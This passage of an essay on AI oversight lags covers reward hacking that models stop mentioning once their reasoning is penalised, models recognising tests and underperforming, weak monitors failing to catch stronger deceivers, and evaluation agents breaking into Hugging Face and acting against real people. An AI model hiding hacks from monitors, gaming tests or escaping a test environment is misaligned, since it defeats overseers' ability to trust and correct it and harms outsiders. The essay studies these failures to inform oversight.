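An overseer who searched this model's reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have thought the problem had more than halved, but the solutions suggest that it grew by about a quarter. The last two rows together give a rough estimate of what the overseer would have missed. For every 100 reward hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. By the end there would have been about 126 hacks, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Talk of shortcuts fell much more, by 61%, because that measure counts words and the model apparently wrote less about each hack.

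Google also did a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and wasn't part of any product.

Google gives this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is the closest thing to a remedy so far, but it preserves the old check rather than replacing it. It also depends on every training run being set up correctly, which outsiders can't confirm.

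Cheng gives an example of a longer recognition lag. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because no test for that ability existed yet.

One possible replacement is to monitor the model's internal activity instead of its words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which such a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about its grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. These monitors would help most where the written reasoning doesn't mention the grader. But developers are still experimenting with them and haven't agreed on a standard one.

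### Models that recognise a test

In March 2024 an Anthropic employee reported that Claude 3 Opus, during a routine test of its memory for long documents, had remarked that it might be taking a test. By 2025 evaluators were measuring how often models did this, and Google's October 2026 report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Evaluators therefore recognized almost immediately that models may notice when they are being tested, but they still have no remedy in general use.

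Making tests more realistic helps, but more capable models are also better at detecting what is artificial, so evaluators may have to keep improving their tests just to keep them as effective as before. Observing models in real use is more reliable because there is no test to detect. However, that evidence arrives only after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model, and it can't cover rare situations until they happen.

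### Safety duties in law

Lawmakers have taken years to adapt. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and its draft had no separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. The final law of June 2024 added such duties. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

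| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | none, but fines only from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses | June 2024 | December 2027 | from August 2026 |
| EU, AI in regulated products | June 2024 | August 2028 | from August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | none |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | from about March 2026 |

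The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, in the same 2026 regulation that gave companies more time to mark AI-generated media. It did so partly because the technical standards for complying weren't ready, so some of the delay comes from the lack of an agreed way to check compliance. Developers of general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for those models.

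California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in September 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since three months after the signing, large developers have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The original text would have taken effect 90 days after signing.

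California finished sooner than the EU partly because its law, SB 53, required less. Developers must publish a safety plan, which needs no new technical standard. They still choose the tests and describe the results themselves, much as McKesson's managers chose what their auditors saw. SB 53 requires them to disclose the role of any outside evaluators, but not to use them. The EU's regulator can test a general-purpose model itself, which is closer to a source check, though this still depends on tests that the model can't recognise or exploit.

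### After the break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A month is quick for an outside investigation; the review of how American futures regulators missed the Peregrine fraud took about half a year. The lawsuit tries to make the company best able to prevent the next incident pay for this one. American shops bought chip terminals after a similar shift in who pays, but they knew the rule and its starting date in advance. AI developers won't know what this case requires of them until a court decides it or the parties settle.

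OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, had played no part in the break-in, but that early tests couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". The next generation of models was nearly ready while people were still working out how to respond to the previous generation's break-in.

AISI's response to an incident of its own is a clearer example of an institution changing a check. In August, it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its work around 1 October.

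This took at most about two months from the public report. AISI owned the tests, could stop them without asking anyone and used security methods that already existed. The futures regulators were about as quick after Peregrine collapsed, for similar reasons. Tighter security keeps an agent inside a test, but it doesn't make the test's result more reliable.

### Which lags are months and which are years

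Each lag in the table runs to December 2026 if the remedy isn't in general use. For the laws, the lag runs from ChatGPT's release to the date their duties take effect.

| What had to change | Problem appears | Recognised | In general use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AISI's own tests | by August 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026, mostly | about 2 months |
| AISI's first cyber ranges | April 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 months |
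| Checks based on written reasoning | March 2025 | March 2025 | not yet | ≥1 year 9 months |
| Tests open to reward hacking | September 2024 | September 2024 | not yet | ≥2 years 3 months |
| Tests that models recognise | March 2024 | March 2024 | not yet | ≥2 years 9 months |
| EU duties, general-purpose models | November 2022 | by 2023 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| California's duties | November 2022 | by 2024 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
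| New York's duties | November 2022 | by 2025 | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |

The lags measured in months come from a single organisation, AISI, which could change its own tests. "General use" is a generous label for these cases, because it means use at AISI and not across the industry. Some of the lags measured in years arose because legislatures were slow to agree on duties that developers could have met much sooner. Others, for reward hacking, written reasoning and test recognition, are mostly technical, because nobody has yet shown that a replacement works. Banknote issuers were in a similar position when they had to invent polymer notes, except that they could test a new note by trying to copy it.

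Recognition has taken almost no time in most rows. Developers and evaluators look for these failures and often publish them. But the dates are publication dates, and a company may have known about a problem earlier. Like the historical table, this one also omits undiscovered failures.

The legal lags depend heavily on the starting date. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the natural start for rules about powerful AI in general, California's lag is 37 months and the EU's is 32. September 2024 is a better start if the problem is models that produce misleading test results, and it shortens the lags to 15 and 11 months. But the EU's legislators had finished writing their law before that problem appeared in a leading model, so they deserve little credit for a quick response.

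## Whether AI oversight will lag as the earlier institutions did

AI overseers have spotted most of the known failures quickly, but several still have no remedy. Some people expect oversight to fall further behind than banks and courts did. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough to leave time to adapt, and still others think the outcome depends on how well people prepare before dangerous abilities become common.

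### The case for a longer lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the way tools change first and the laws and habits for dealing with them change later. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, for example, but states began passing lasting compensation laws only around 1910. In 2011 the law professor Gary Marchant called the legal version the "pacing problem". He thought it was getting worse because technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down.

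The first AI safety laws only partly fit this pattern. They took about three years rather than forty, but they mostly let developers choose their own tests.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives a reason for delay that doesn't depend on slow legislatures. With AI, each extra piece of work takes very little effort to produce, but someone still has to examine each disputed case. If AI increases the number of documents a hundredfold and nobody hires more reviewers, a 30-minute review shrinks to 18 seconds. The essay cites a system at the insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A person still signed off on every decision, so human review seemed to be in place.

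AI systems may themselves adapt to the checks. A forged banknote stays the same after it is printed, so the forger has to learn what went wrong and make a better one. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) describes a cycle in which each side adapts to the other's changes, using the game of Go as an example. The program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with a new kind of move, and Lee beat it once with an equally unexpected reply. Researchers later used another AI to find a weakness that amateurs could exploit against top programs.

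That paper is a thought experiment, but there is real evidence of the same thing. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and within a single training run the model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts.

### How much models improve during a lag

Forgery technology also improved more slowly than AI is improving. The share of American counterfeits made on computers doubled about once a year in the late 1990s, which alarmed officials. The best-known measure of AI ability doubles about three times a year, although the two figures measure different things.

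METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this measure, the time horizon, as the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours.

If an overseer takes L months to introduce a new check and the horizon doubles every d months, then

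growth during the lag = 2^(L/d).

METR's first estimate, in 2025, was that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months. Its revision in early 2026 showed much faster growth since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts that growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's update of November 2026 found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

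| Lag | A case with that lag | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Security of AISI's tests | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | AISI's new cyber range | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 year | – | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years 8 months | EU duties for general-purpose models | 24 times | 256 times |
| 5 years | MD5 certificates | 380 times | 33,000 times |

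The lower rows are very sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That is reassuring for a one-year forecast, but over five years a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 104,000-fold growth and one of 4.4 months gives 13,000-fold.

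The formula also stops giving meaningful forecasts over long periods. If a model can do an eight-hour task today, growth of 380 times would let it do a task that takes one person about a year and a half, and growth of 33,000 times would let it do one that takes more than a century. Over 16 years, the median historical lag, even the slower rate gives growth of about 180 million times.

### Why task length isn't skill at deception

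An eightfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't make it eight times better at fooling a checker. Equal multiples of task length aren't even equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

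METR's measure also comes from software tasks, many of which a computer can mark. Deceiving an overseer requires other abilities, such as predicting what the overseer will look at. These may improve faster or slower than programming. In its November update, METR tested models on some work that calls for judgement, and they did worse at it than at coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities used in AI research are getting harder to measure. Even a model that could deceive an overseer may not try to.

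The effect of growing ability also depends on the check. A telephone call to the real bank would have exposed Wasendorf's forgeries even if they had been far better. The formula is therefore most worrying for feature checks.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly how often a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Models of different strengths played games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and a weaker model looks for it.

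They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points for every one of their opponent's. Skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception both rose with general ability over a middle range, but were roughly flat below and above it. The slopes differed between games, so a gain in general ability might help the deceiver a lot in one game and very little in another.

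They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to work: five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
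|---|---|
| Debate | 52% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 14% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10% |
| War game | 9% |

The rates fell further as the gap widened, which is good evidence that a weaker judge can't rely on inspection alone. But the games gave overseers few of the source checks a real developer could use, such as protected logs, so the percentages aren't a forecast for any laboratory. There is also no accepted way to convert growth in task length into Elo points, so these results can't be combined with the formula.

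### The case that slow diffusion leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and other general technologies did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from building products with it, and from the slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. A model can do well in a test long before anyone has turned it into a product that a hospital or bank can use.

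Each stage takes time, and an institution that uses AI can use that time to improve its checks. A hospital that adopts an AI tool one department at a time will probably see its mistakes before every department depends on it. The long lags of American chip cards and other payment technology support this view, because organisations are often slow to replace equipment that still works. When Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the evidence, they also found little disruption from AI to employment or economic growth.

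However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* limits the slow-diffusion argument to economic effects, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. OnlyFake's customers, for example, could try a fake passport image on a bank the day they bought it. Misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

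For security, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a different precedent. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some software flaws, and anyone could download these tools. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the software, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

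Slow diffusion probably helps least with the hardest parts of AI oversight. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is ready, and reward hacking starts during training, before there is a product to adopt. Slow diffusion therefore helps a bank deciding how to supervise an AI loan officer much more than it helps a laboratory deciding whether to trust its own model.

The essay's argument also doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a review notes on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work.

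### The case for preparing early

The third group thinks people can shorten the lag by adapting before they have to. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. People can make a harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To counter a fake recording in an election, for example, a country could criminalise election interference, give voters ways to check where a recording came from, and investigate openly or even rerun the vote.

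Bernardi and colleagues recommend a continuous cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it works. The first three steps resemble the recognition, decision and rollout lags. Most of the historical delay came at the second and third steps. They also expect difficulty at those two steps, and note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

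They would rather not depend only on controlling the models, because those controls weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". A new ability first appears in a few expensive models. Until cheaper models catch up, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. A government could use the time to help power companies improve their security, or to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

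Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the model's spread, for example by not letting people download it at first. Researchers can forecast the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

The replacement of SHA-1 is the best historical evidence that AI oversight might not lag. Browser makers finished replacing it at about the time of the first public collision, but they needed most of the twelve years' warning that cryptographers had given them. Of the twelve finished historical cases, only the one involving brokers' bank statements had a remedy in general use within two years of the problem being recognized, and that remedy was already on sale.

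The buffer for AI may be much shorter than two years. Toner writes that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan now put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If they are right, most of the preparation has to happen before an ability appears.

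Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less optimistic about the risk of losing control of AI systems, and thinks that very fast progress could overwhelm any preparation. The buffer doesn't protect a developer from its own newest model, because the developer is the first to have it. The developer's equivalent is the time between training a model and relying on it, which can be very short.

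### What overseers have that banks and courts didn't

A handful of companies make the leading models, whereas thousands of engravers could copy a Bank of England note. These companies can record everything a model does and rerun a test thousands of times. They can also examine its internal activity, which no bank could do with a forger. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the UK's institute was not getting access to leading models before release. By 2026 it was testing some of them with their safeguards switched off.

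AI could also do some of the checking. That might fix the mismatch described in the Stanford essay, since an AI reviewer can read a hundred times as many documents without spending less time on each. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, models may be more helpful for routine inspection than for inventing new tests. An AI reviewer may also miss the same things as the model it checks.

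AI overseers face a serious disadvantage compared with the earlier institutions, because they often have no independent source to ask. A bank can confirm a balance, but nobody can confirm the answer to a new research question or that a ten-year business plan will work. The problem is greatest for work that depends on judgement, since overseers can rerun code and check proofs by computer.

The companies being checked also compete to sell the models. A central bank had no reason to help forgers work faster, whereas an AI developer earns more if its next model is more capable. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial competition can make the risks worse.

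AI oversight has some of the eight features that might have shortened past lags, listed here by how well the historical evidence supports them.

| Feature | Does AI oversight have it? |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper can impose a change | Partly: there are few leading developers, but no body can bind them all |
| The party able to fix the problem bears the loss | Not reliably: California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a test |
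| Old objects can be recalled | Yes for models that run on a developer's computers, no for models people have downloaded |
| A public scandal forces action | Yes: the Hugging Face break-in |
| Frauds are reported and pooled | Beginning, under the California and EU rules |
| A source check is available | For some work, such as code and proofs |
| Checks are designed to be replaced | Yes for tests, much less so for laws |
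| The institution tries to forge its own objects | Yes: researchers train models to misbehave |

Replaceable tests and deliberate attempts to fool them are the features AI oversight has most fully, but they have the weakest historical support. The two features with the strongest support are only partly in place. A developer can impose a new check on its own models in weeks, as AISI did with its own tests. But no one can impose one on all developers, as the browser makers did on certificate authorities, and a company that delays a release to test it properly may lose customers to one that doesn't.

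A scandal would also help AI oversight less than it helped the futures brokers' regulators, who could require electronic confirmation at once because it was already on sale. Another break-in might force developers to secure their tests, but it wouldn't produce a test that models can't recognise.

### Slowing the technology

Overseers can also try to make the doubling time longer. Doubling d has the same effect in the formula as halving L. Banknote issuers had a small success at this when they persuaded manufacturers to build copiers that do not copy money. They needed the cooperation of a fairly small number of companies, as AI overseers would.

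On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as compatible with building smarter AI. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the document, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That criticism is fair if each developer judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone else does.

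Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit. A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving each possible word a probability. A perplexity of 8 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

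On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Researchers usually measure perplexity after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful. Kaplan objects that perplexity therefore misses a lot of ability, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

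The last objection is probably the most important for oversight. Højmark and colleagues found that a model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. A limit on perplexity could slow progress while shifting effort to reinforcement learning, which makes test results harder to trust.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

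Even that would matter a great deal. If the growth in task length slowed by the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would become 7.7 months. During a lag as long as the EU's, 2 years and 8 months, the horizon would then grow about 18-fold instead of 256-fold. Across Ivanov's whole range, it would grow between 7-fold and 64-fold.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a slower pace too, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He also wants laws requiring audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

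*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones. That is long enough to run an existing test but far too short to build a new one. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range in four days, but designing, building and securing that range took five months of AISI's seven-month lag.

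Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The history of chip cards partly supports him, since the card companies could have imposed their liability rule years earlier but nobody made them. But the browser makers set and enforced strict rules without a law requiring it, partly because their own users were at risk. Voluntary limits might work if outsiders can verify them and if companies that keep to them don't lose business to those that don't.

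### The forecast for 2027

Oversight institutions may have very little time to adapt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best of them and lose the AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

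Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their fuller model gives February 2027.

This is serious evidence, but much of it rests on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%, so either progress was surprisingly fast or the estimate is too high.

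Their record suggests that events will come somewhat later than they forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. If their new forecast is too fast by the same proportion, an event they expect at the end of 2027 would happen between May and August 2028.

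Most other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did especially badly. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

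At the historical pace, few of the remedies that don't yet exist are likely to arrive in time, even with the later dates. The median decision took seven years, and the median rollout took four. Some of the EU's duties don't begin until August 2028.

AI might speed up oversight research too, which is the best reason to doubt that comparison. If it can help build stronger models, it may also help find better ways to test them. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations is evidence against relying on this yet, although the next generation of models could change that. Faster research also wouldn't do much to shorten delays in legislatures or persuade a competitor to adopt a check that drives away customers.

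Developers could still spread existing checks within a year. The accountants changed their rules and the futures regulators had electronic checks running within a year of the frauds that embarrassed them. For AI, the nearest equivalents are embedded evaluators, logs that models can't alter, and independent repetition of important results. Lifland and colleagues don't think such steps would be enough. They believe companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.
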